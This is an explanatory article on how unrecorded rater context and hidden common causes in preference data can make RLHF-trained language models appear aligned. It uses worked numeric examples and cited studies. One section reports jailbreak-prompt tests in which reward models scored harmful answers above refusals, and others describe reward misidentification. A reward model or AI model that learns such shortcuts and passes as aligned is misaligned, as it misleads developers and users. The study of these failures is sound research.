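# Unmeasured common causes behind apparent alignment in preference data and evaluations

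## How a hidden common cause can make a model look aligned

An AI system is usually called aligned when it acts on the values its developers meant to give it. Nobody can directly observe those values in a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, so developers infer them from its behaviour. If people prefer the model's answers to those of an earlier model, or the model does well on a safety test, the developers conclude that training has worked. Apparent alignment is agreement with human judgements, or with a test's standard of safe conduct, that is taken as a sign that the model has learned the intended values.

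If smokers drink more coffee than other people, coffee drinkers will have more lung cancer than other people even if coffee is harmless. Smoking is a common cause, or confounder, because it influences both coffee drinking and cancer and so makes them correlate. A researcher who has recorded who smokes can compare smokers who drink coffee with smokers who don't. Without that record, the researcher will find a real and repeatable correlation and may well conclude that coffee causes cancer. Records of human judgements about language models also leave out a great deal, and some of what they leave out influences both the material a model learns from and how people later judge the model.

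### From comparisons to a score

Preference data record which of two answers to a prompt a rater preferred. Raters are often paid workers and sometimes ordinary chatbot users. Developers use these records to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant approach to aligning them. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single numerical score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the starting model.

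The usual link between a rater's choice and the reward model's number is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.39 gives it 80%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all recorded pairs. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of both answers leaves every probability unchanged, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

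The formula gives each answer one score, the same for every rater, and treats disagreement only as chance. The records also contain little about the rater. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a typical data set holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice, often a timestamp, and less reliably an identifier for the rater. It seldom holds what the rater had read beforehand, how long the shift had lasted or how heavy the workload was. Hidden context is anything of this kind that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model.

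Developers test both the reward model and the finished language model. They test the reward model on comparisons kept out of training and count how often it ranks a pair as the rater did. They test the language model either by having raters, or a judge model (a language model that stands in for them), compare its answers with another model's, or by putting it through scenarios built to probe its conduct. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used 11,188 scenarios of the latter kind, in which two values favor different actions and the model must take one. A language model scored how far each action served a given value, and these scores were averaged to give a figure between 0 and 1.

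A reward model that scores well on a benchmark does not necessarily produce a good language model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the distance between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model the "proxy gap". The gap arises partly because the two settings involve different text. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes, during training the reward model scores only the training prompts and the language model's current answers, which may look little like the ranked pairs in a benchmark. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) did strongly predict how well reward models picked the best of several finished answers. For full RLHF, however, the outcome also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family, which hints that a good score can have more than one source.

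### What it would mean to have learned a value

A reward model can agree with raters for the wrong reason, so agreement is not enough to define having learned a value. A stricter definition is that the model has learned the value if its score stays right when the circumstances that accompanied the value in the data change. This idea comes from causal statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that a causal model's predictions generally hold up when somebody intervenes on the system, while a non-causal model's predictions can be badly wrong. Its method is to collect the models whose accuracy does not vary across experimental settings and look for the causal model among them.

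The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards in training, so an observer could not have determined from the agent's success there which of the two it had learned to do.

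Values in language models are harder to separate than coins and locations, because nobody has a full list of the relevant circumstances. Liu and colleagues trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to 66 values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the spillover from one to the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Measures based on the models' internal activations predicted it better (0.45) but still left most of the pattern unexplained. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A model can therefore score high on the value a developer trained for and still change in unexpected ways elsewhere.

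### The jargon example

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a population of medical experts and untrained users. Experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of technical terms, and like such answers more than untrained users do. The numbers below are invented to show the consequences exactly.

A company collects 1,000 comparisons, 500 from experts and 500 from laypeople. Because experts ask the technical questions, 400 of their comparisons are between a jargon-rich answer and a plain one, while only 100 of the laypeople's are. Experts prefer the jargon-rich answer 80% of the time, and laypeople prefer it 30% of the time. The company does not record who is an expert, and in this example the wording of the prompts does not reveal it.

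| Raters | Jargon against plain | Other pairs | Jargon preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 400 | 100 | 320 (80%) |
| Laypeople | 100 | 400 | 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The company has only the bottom row. A reward model fitted to it gives jargon a lead of 0.85 over plain language, which corresponds to raters preferring jargon 70% of the time. If the company had randomly chosen which raters saw the jargon contrast, experts and laypeople would have seen it equally often. The overall preference for jargon would then have been 55%, halfway between the experts' 80% and the laypeople's 30%, and the lead would have been only 0.20. For laypeople alone, the lead is −0.85.

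The 15-point gap between 70% and 55% is the product of two differences. Experts make up 80% of the raters who saw the contrast but 50% of all raters, a difference of 0.3, and their liking for jargon exceeds the laypeople's by 0.5. If either difference were zero, the distortion would vanish, so expertise must affect both what raters see and what they prefer for the distortion to occur.

These percentages are all accurate. Both groups may even be applying the same value, that an answer should help its reader understand, and making opposite choices because they are different readers. The 70% depends partly on who was asked, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about jargon alone. A language model trained on these scores will write jargon for everybody, and it will look aligned because raters recruited in the same way will approve of it 70% of the time.

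### Four structures under one name

Researchers would usually call expertise a confounder here, correctly, but they also use the word for several other arrangements that can produce the same 70%. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) found no consensus on a formal definition, even in statistics. Traditionally, a confounder is a variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both exposure and outcome. That definition fails because controlling for such a variable sometimes introduces bias. VanderWeele and Shpitser instead propose that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of variables such that controlling for them removes the distortion. They also note that methodologists mostly use the word informally, if at all.

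Loose use of "confounding" is easy to find in work on reward models. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, call the length of an answer a "confounding factor". They explain that length may share a cause with quality, that data collection may be biased, and that raters may simply like longer answers. These are different situations, and in the last, length is simply a cause of the preference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a chain from the response through surface features such as length to the reward model's estimate, calls those features a mediator, and then proposes a remedy for "surface-feature confounding". The label matters because it suggests a remedy. Four causal structures need to be distinguished, and the jargon example can take the form of each.

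In the example above, expertise is a **common cause** of which pair a rater sees and which answer the rater prefers (*pair the rater sees ← expertise → answer the rater prefers*). If the company knew which raters were experts, it could estimate the preference within each group and weight the groups by their share of all raters, which recovers 55%. Assigning pairs at random achieves the same without that knowledge, because then neither expertise nor any other variable, including those nobody thought of, influences which pair a rater sees. Interpreting the result causally requires some further formal conditions, such as every kind of rater having some chance of seeing every kind of pair.

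Suppose the company compares a new model with an old one, and the new one wins 70% of the time because it uses more technical terms. Jargon is then a **mediator**, because the choice of model affects wins through it (*new model → more jargon → more wins*). Comparing the models at equal levels of jargon can show whether the new one is better in other respects, but it no longer measures the whole difference between them. Whether to remove the effect of jargon depends on whether jargon serves the model's readers better, which no calculation can settle. Answer length is often a mediator too.

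**Selection of the data.** Whether a record is kept can depend on both the answer preferred and the reviewer's taste. Suppose the company did draw lots, and 275 of 500 raters chose jargon, the correct 55%. A reviewer who likes technical writing then discards 107 of the 225 records in which the plain answer won, judging them poor work, so 70% of the remaining 393 favour jargon. Adjusting for expertise would not remove this bias, because it arose after the raters made their judgements. The company has to keep the discarded records or model how they came to be discarded. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) describes a standard way to model this, which gives more weight to the kinds of record likely to go missing. It works only if the analyst has measured whatever caused records to be discarded.

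Ghafouri and colleagues report that developers commonly filter data this way, by dropping or downweighting items on which raters disagree. In their own experiments, removing the raters who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They see that filter as an improvement, and it may be one, but the result also shows how much the verdicts can depend on which raters are kept.

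**Shared source.** *Training comparisons ← source → test comparisons.* If the company recruits its raters through one hospital, both its training data and its test data will contain too many experts. Strictly speaking, this is another common cause, but it acts on two data sets rather than on two variables within one. It makes the test agree with the training data, whatever that data contains. Adjusting the training data better doesn't remove the same bias from the test, so the company needs test comparisons from another source.

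An analyst cannot tell from the records alone which structure produced them. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) explains that two of the four, mediation and confounding, are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) constructs data sets that show how a wrong guess about the structure can lead to a wrong estimate. In each, a one-unit increase in X appears to raise an outcome Y by 1 unit, and a third variable Z correlates with X at 0.7. If Z is a common cause of X and Y, adjusting for it lowers the estimate to 0.50, which is the true effect. If Z is a common effect of X and Y, as in selection, adjusting for it gives a similar estimate, 0.55, but the true effect is 1. If Z is a mediator, adjusting for it lowers the estimate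 to zero, which is correct for the effect of X that bypasses Z but wrong for the whole effect.

They advise checking what came first. Adjusting only for things fixed before the exposure prevents the mistakes with mediators and common effects, though not every mistake. A rater's profession passes this check, but the length of a model's answer does not if the developer wants to evaluate the model.

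### Why a held-out test confirms the error

The standard safeguard against a reward model that has merely memorised its examples is a held-out test, in which developers split the comparisons at random, train on most of them and test on the rest. In the jargon example, this test works as intended and finds nothing wrong. If developers collect another 1,000 comparisons in the same way, about 350 of the 500 raters who face the contrast will again choose jargon, which matches the reward model's prediction of 70%.

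Its accuracy on those pairs is also 70%, the highest any reward model can reach without data on whether each rater is an expert or a layperson. With that data, it could reach 78% by predicting that experts prefer jargon (320 correct) and laypeople prefer plain language (70 correct). But the eight-point gap looks like the ordinary disagreement found in all preference data. On laypeople's comparisons alone, the reward model ranks 30% of pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

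More data of the same kind makes the result look more reliable. The standard error of the estimate is about 2 percentage points with 500 jargon comparisons and 0.2 with 50,000, but the estimate converges on 70%, not 55% or 30%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general argument about a different hidden variable, the rater's state of mind while working. The reward model fits an average of the preferences raters express in their various states. If those states vary independently around a stable centre, their effects average out in a larger data set. But if strain shifts judgements in one direction for a long period, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when each rater's state is independent of the others'. That such a shift exists in real preference data is still a hypothesis, and they offer a plan for an audit but no measurements.

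Machine-learning researchers found the same limit in image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in particular corners. The network did well on new pictures made the same way but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. They argue that as long as the test pictures follow the training pattern, test results can't show whether a network has learned a rule about location or one about shape, and that making a data set orders of magnitude larger does not remove opportunities for such shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) extends the point to medical imaging, language and other applications, where models that did equally well on held-out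 data behaved very differently in use.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models predicted between 93% and 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, but robots trained to maximise the learned scores often failed. A robot meant to scratch an itch succeeded 1.3% of the time, against 97% for one trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt had brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so moving it further towards the head usually also meant moving it closer to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The reward models scored these failures higher than the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward. Their inputs included every relevant variable,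 so the result shows more about the weakness of held-out accuracy as a test than about the effect of a hidden cause.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a closer analogue with text. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. Then they varied how strongly the two qualities correlated in training. Accuracy on new examples from the same source barely changed, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap between the two tests was already about five points with no correlation, and the correlation of 0.9 roughly doubled it. Testing only on same-source examples would have shown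 little of this decline. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the two qualities correlate at 0.63.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that every combination of the two qualities still occurred in their training data, though some were rare, so with unlimited data of the same kind the reward model could in principle have learned to separate them. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem in the jargon example, because the data don't record the rater's expertise.

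A test from a different source can expose the error if the source differs in the relevant respect. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined data sets that researchers had used for this purpose in question answering, each nominally distinct from the training data. The data sets varied greatly in how well they exposed shortcuts, and largely the same shortcuts worked in the training and test sets. In the company's case, comparisons bought from a second hospital would count as a new data set by the usual standard but would still give a result near 70%.

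## Differences among raters that the data do not record

In the jargon example, the company never recorded which raters were medical experts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses how Bradley–Terry training treats such hidden context. The utility u(a, z) measures how good an answer a is in context z. The rater's choice depends on z, but the reward model receives only a. The context may be the rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention or the instruction the rater was following.

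Hidden context is therefore a broader category than hidden common causes. A rater's income can affect which answers the rater prefers without affecting which answers the rater sees. In that case, the recorded percentages do not have the distortion that turned 55% into 70%. They can still mislead, because training has to combine the preferences of people who want different things into one score per answer.

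### How training turns comparisons into a ranking

Suppose that in every context the rater picks the answer with the higher utility, and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The share of comparisons that a wins against b, written p(a, b), is then the share of contexts in which a is the better answer (with ties counted as half). By how much it is better leaves no trace in the data. The Borda count of an answer is its average share of wins against all the answers in the set A:

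BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here |A| is the number of answers, and comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts.

The reason is visible in the training loss. Training adjusts each score r(a) until no small change improves the fit, and at that point

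Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is a's actual number of wins, and the right side is the number that the fitted scores predict. Training therefore matches each answer's total but may get individual pairings wrong. If a has a higher score than a′, then r(a) − r(b) exceeds r(a′) − r(b) for every opponent b, so a's predicted total is higher, and its actual total must be higher too. The proof adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a solution always exists, and the penalty leaves the order unchanged. The proof also assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real preference data meet these conditions only roughly, and the exact result no longer holds when pairings are uneven.

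Average utility, the mean of u(a, z) over all contexts, is the obvious alternative to the Borda count. The two rank answers in the same order if the deviations from average utility due to hidden context are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Raters who are equally careless about every answer would produce such deviations. The orders can differ when one answer divides people much more than another does.

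### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say that 80% of the users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 units. (The sizes of the loss and gain are invented.) The average effect of showing the information is

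0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Yet 80% of the comparisons go against the answer with the grant information. A reward model will score that answer 1.39 below the one without the information, and a language model trained on those scores will learn to leave the information out. In a test on the same customers, 80% will approve of its answers.

A better algorithm would not help if it had only the comparisons to learn from. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average effect would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be the better policy by this standard. Yet the comparisons would be the same in both cases, with 80% against including the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone, however many, gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population.

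The two orders can differ even when the majority in every pairing prefers the option with the higher average utility, so majority rule need not be the cause. The invented numbers below give an example.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility for 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

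If answer A beats answers B and C with 60% of the votes each, and B beats C with 100%, training still ranks B first because B wins so often against C. Without C in the data, A would rank above B, so the ranking of two answers can depend on a third that is nobody's first choice. The majority could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport this way, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

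Average utility may not be the right standard either. It gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. This helps the low-income students here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be quite dangerous in other cases. The Borda count uses only the rank each person gives an answer, so it discounts strong preferences of every kind.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

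Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the model outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the loss for a comparison that a won against b is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters split over an answer, the model can fit their choices by giving it a large s, which pulls its predicted chance of winning towards one half against strong and weak opponents alike. A second, "categorical" version assigns a probability to each of several fixed utility levels. In both, the spread represents disagreement in the data and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the data set grows.

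The method also yields a measure of how much hidden context matters in a data set as a whole:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

The r² value is the share of the variation in utility that the visible text accounts for. A value of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect, and lower values point to a larger effect.

They first tried the method on artificial answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the utility either twice the number or zero. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count falls from about 0.9 to about 0.5, because half the time these answers lose to nearly everything. Ordinary training followed the Borda count closely. The new method correctly gave the answers above 0.8 a wide spread.

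A realistic test requires data with a hidden variable whose value is known. One such data set is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released publicly and which was introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. Anthropic collected the two parts separately. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that workers on the harmlessness part also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If someone merges the two parts and drops the label, the reward model's training data no longer records which standard each worker applied.

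Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They also collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data | r² (mean and spread) | r² (categorical) | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
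|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

These results are for models from 2023, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Hiding an important variable should lower r², and it fell from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate halves to 0.53 for the merged data. The categorical version shows a similar fall. But the level of r² depends heavily on the version. The categorical version gives 0.53 for the harmless half alone, the same as the other version gives for the merged data. A developer can therefore use one version to compare data sets, but can't infer much from a single value. r² also doesn't identify the hidden variable. Merging the halves also mixed two kinds of prompt, so the change of standard may not explain the whole fall.

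The two right-hand columns show how such a mixture can look like alignment. The reward model trained on both halves agrees with raters about helpfulness almost as often as the one trained on helpfulness alone, and it looks much safer. But it still scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, and that answer is often the more "helpful" one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced how often the harmful answer was preferred on jailbreak prompts by ranking answers on the bottom 1% point of their score distributions. For a prompt requesting an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign, the harmful article had a higher mean score than the refusal but a much wider spread, so its bottom 1% point was lower. With this cautious rule, the categorical version preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts and was right about helpfulness 66.2% of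 the time. Ranked on their means, both new versions did worse on jailbreaks than ordinary training (30.5% and 32.1%, against 25.1%), so the improvement came from the cautious rule and not from modelling rater disagreement alone.

A separate distribution for each answer also does not show who disagreed. Suppose two answers each please half the raters and annoy the other half. The distributions are the same whether one half dislikes both answers or each half dislikes one, but only in the first case does the same group lose both times. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, and instead learn a set of reward functions without group labels. They shuffle the recorded preferences and go through them one at a time, discarding candidate functions that fail each one. Different shuffles tend to keep functions suited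 to different people. Their guarantee that the undominated policies include the best one for every group holds only for noiseless data. They accept that the objection matters mainly for tasks with several connected steps, and less for judging a single chatbot answer.

### What studies of raters' backgrounds found

A hidden variable can cause this problem only if it changes judgements. Researchers have mostly looked at demographic variables, which are easy to ask about. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encourages them. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The difference by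 gender was much smaller (61% of women and 55% of men).

With groups of that size, the margin of error on the 34-point gap is about 27 points either way. Homan and colleagues also chose the conversation as an illustration. Their full study covers 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers used statistical models that let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, and found that race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters. The researchers had also removed 31 raters as unreliable after checking their answers by hand, and one warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. Such a filter can remove people with rare views as well as careless ones.

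Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had raters in the same two countries judge 990 of these conversations, then repeated the exercise four months later with a largely new group. Each round had 96 raters, about 40 of whom answered 24 safety questions about each conversation. Ratings differed between India and the United States, and between women and men. On around a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. Data sets usually have only three to five ratings per item, which can easily hide such a split, because three raters drawn at random from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time.

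Nineteen people took part in both rounds, and eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, one as many as 3,199 times. These counts can't be turned into rates because the number of answers each person repeated is not given. Some hidden context therefore varies within a person, and a full demographic profile would not capture it.

Raters differ on more than the safety of provocative conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about topics they chose and to rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. Part of this could reflect different questions, since participants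 chose the topics. But Kirk and colleagues also found that preferences differed among people who had asked essentially the same thing, such as whether God exists.

They then simulated letting a random sample of participants choose a favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. When only US men chose, the result was worse for the US population as a whole than when a representative sample of the same size chose. When 100 White participants chose, the population average was, if anything, higher than with a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement. No model suited everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the people who saw it beside three others.

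Some studies find that different groups of raters make very similar choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had 550 raters choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each dilemma. One action showed one of four traits, including empathy and assertiveness, and the other went against it. Raters from England, from the United States and from elsewhere each chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any trait, and the largest gap between age groups was six points.

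These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not report race, most of their raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and advice about a difficult colleague is less likely to divide people by background than a remark about lynching. The rates they reported are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas. Two groups could disagree about every dilemma and still choose the empathetic action equally often, if the disagreements cancelled out. Stable averages rule out one group generally favouring empathy more than another, but they don't show that the groups agree about particular cases.

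### Group averages and individual variation

Individual raters in the same study often disagreed, even though the group averages were close. The language models did not reproduce that disagreement. On dilemmas that split the raters evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on average. A model can therefore match the average of every demographic group while giving nearly everyone the same advice on questions that divide them.

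Even a wide gap between groups can leave most of the variation among individuals unexplained. Suppose equal numbers of White and Black raters judge the lynching conversation, and 36% of the White raters and 70% of the Black raters call it unsafe, the rates Homan and colleagues observed. Knowing a rater's race raises the share of verdicts one can guess correctly from 53% to 67%, but race accounts for only about 12% of the variance in verdicts. The remaining 88% is disagreement within each group.

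*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing directly. The researchers trained a language model to predict people's ratings, giving it either no information about the rater, their demographics, or some of their earlier ratings. They tested it on people who were not in its training data. Earlier ratings improved the predictions significantly on all four of their large data sets. Demographics generally added little, except on a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation is an obvious clue. When another language model used the earlier ratings to write a short description of the rater's values, the description kept more than 70% of the useful information.

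They also clustered raters by these descriptions. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, two clusters kept 60% of the information about raters, and clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. So the raters do seem to fall into groups, but these don't match the usual demographic categories. A developer who balances the pool by age, gender and race, or adjusts for them afterwards, may still fail to account for most of the hidden context.

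### One pool for training and testing

The effects of these differences would show up in testing if the test used different raters, but it usually doesn't. When developers split comparisons at random, most raters end up in both the training and test sets, so the test measures only how well a model predicts new choices by the same raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from predicting the choices of people who never rated anything.

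They also derive a bound on how far the error measured on the training data can lie from the error over the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs it is, when m is large, roughly

√(2g (W/n + B) / m)

where W is the average variation in error within a single rater's judgements, B is the variation between raters, and g depends only on how certain one wants to be. More judgements per rater shrink W/n towards zero but leave B untouched. Suppose a population divides evenly into two camps. In a random pool of 96 people, the share from one camp will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a million further judgements from the same 96 people will not correct it. For a fixed number of judgements, the bound is smallest with one judgement each from as many raters as possible.

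The bound assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. If they aren't, hiring more of them through the same recruiter won't correct the bias, as with the raters from a single hospital. At the observed rates, for example, about 39% of a pool that is 90% White and 10% Black would call the lynching conversation unsafe, and a reward model would learn that the chatbot's reply was acceptable. New raters from the same pool would back that verdict by 61% to 39%, even though 70% of Black raters would reject it. The majority verdict would change to unsafe if Black raters made up more than 41% of a pool drawn from these two groups. The pool's make-up therefore affects both the training and test comparisons, and the developer may report the result as agreement with "human values".

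OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used workers from one company, Scale AI, both to train its models and to evaluate them, and called this practice "perilous". A model can do well in such an evaluation by fitting the workers' judgements, even if those judgements don't capture what matters. The practice also rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how the workers rate. The paper included samples of the models' writing so that readers could judge the quality.

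Splitting the data by rater, as Sorensen and colleagues did, is an improvement because a reward model can no longer succeed by learning the tastes of particular raters. But it is still a weak test of how well the model predicts the preferences of people the recruiter would never reach.

### Reward models that keep the rater's identity

If the trouble comes from throwing away who said what, the obvious fix is to keep it. Barreto and colleagues give each rater h an individual reward function

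r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

The features φ describe an answer and are the same for everyone, while the weights w_h measure how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. Training fits both to comparisons tagged with an anonymous rater number. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, which takes few examples.

The researchers tested this with artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten examples from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. A conventional reward model did clearly worse, and refitting its final layer to the new rater did not help. Training on pooled data had apparently discarded the features that distinguish raters, and a few examples could not recover them. In a more realistic test, which used existing reward models in place of users,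 the new method equalled or beat the alternatives in most cases, though the test included only examples chosen because those reward models disagreed on them.

Knowing which rater gave each score also helps with differences in how people use rating scales, since one person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. *PEBS* (2026) points out that training on pooled ratings mixes these habits with real differences in quality, and proposes a correction for each rater. But a low score for harm may come from a lenient use of the scale or from a belief that the answer is harmless. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, try to tell these apart by checking whether a rater's higher scores go with more serious violations. They judge seriousness using ratings either from people trained on a fixed set of guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. A rater who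 consistently applies an unusual idea of harm will look unresponsive to severity by either standard.

A rater ID can capture only what stays constant about a person. It would not show which of the two HH-RLHF standards a worker was applying on a given day, or explain why the returning raters in Aroyo and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. It also doesn't help represent people missing from the rater pool, unless they care about the same features as the people in it.

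A personal reward model's accuracy also doesn't prove that it has learned individual taste, since it may have learned only what everybody likes. *TIGER* (2026) controls for this by training a separate reward model for each of five judges of research ideas, two doctoral researchers and three language models. It then compares how well the matching model and the models trained on other judges predict each judge's ratings. Only the matching model's advantage over the others is evidence of individual taste.

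In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalized models because training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. She concedes that personalized models could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their present values or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes universal safety limits within which each model may adapt. If developers learn those limits from pooled comparisons, the limits will again depend on which raters were in the pool.

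## Prompts written by the people who judge the answers

The company in the jargon example had a balanced rater pool, but its estimate was still wrong because experts asked most of the technical questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this can easily happen when raters write their own prompts, and they know of no earlier work on preference learning for alignment that addresses it.

Let C stand for whatever a rater brings to the task, such as a purpose or a profession. If researchers assign prompts at random, C affects only the verdict. This causes the problems that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe but does not distort the recorded percentages. If raters write the prompts, C also affects the prompt, which in turn affects the answers (*verdict ← C → prompt → answers shown*).

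### How a rater's purpose gets into the prompt

In HH-RLHF, the assigned task set each worker's purpose, which was either to seek help from a chatbot or to provoke it. Workers trying to provoke it picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and training treats the other answer as the better one. Their choices pushed the conversation in a harmful direction, so a worker's purpose shaped the later prompts as well as the first. Bai and colleagues believe this made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless.

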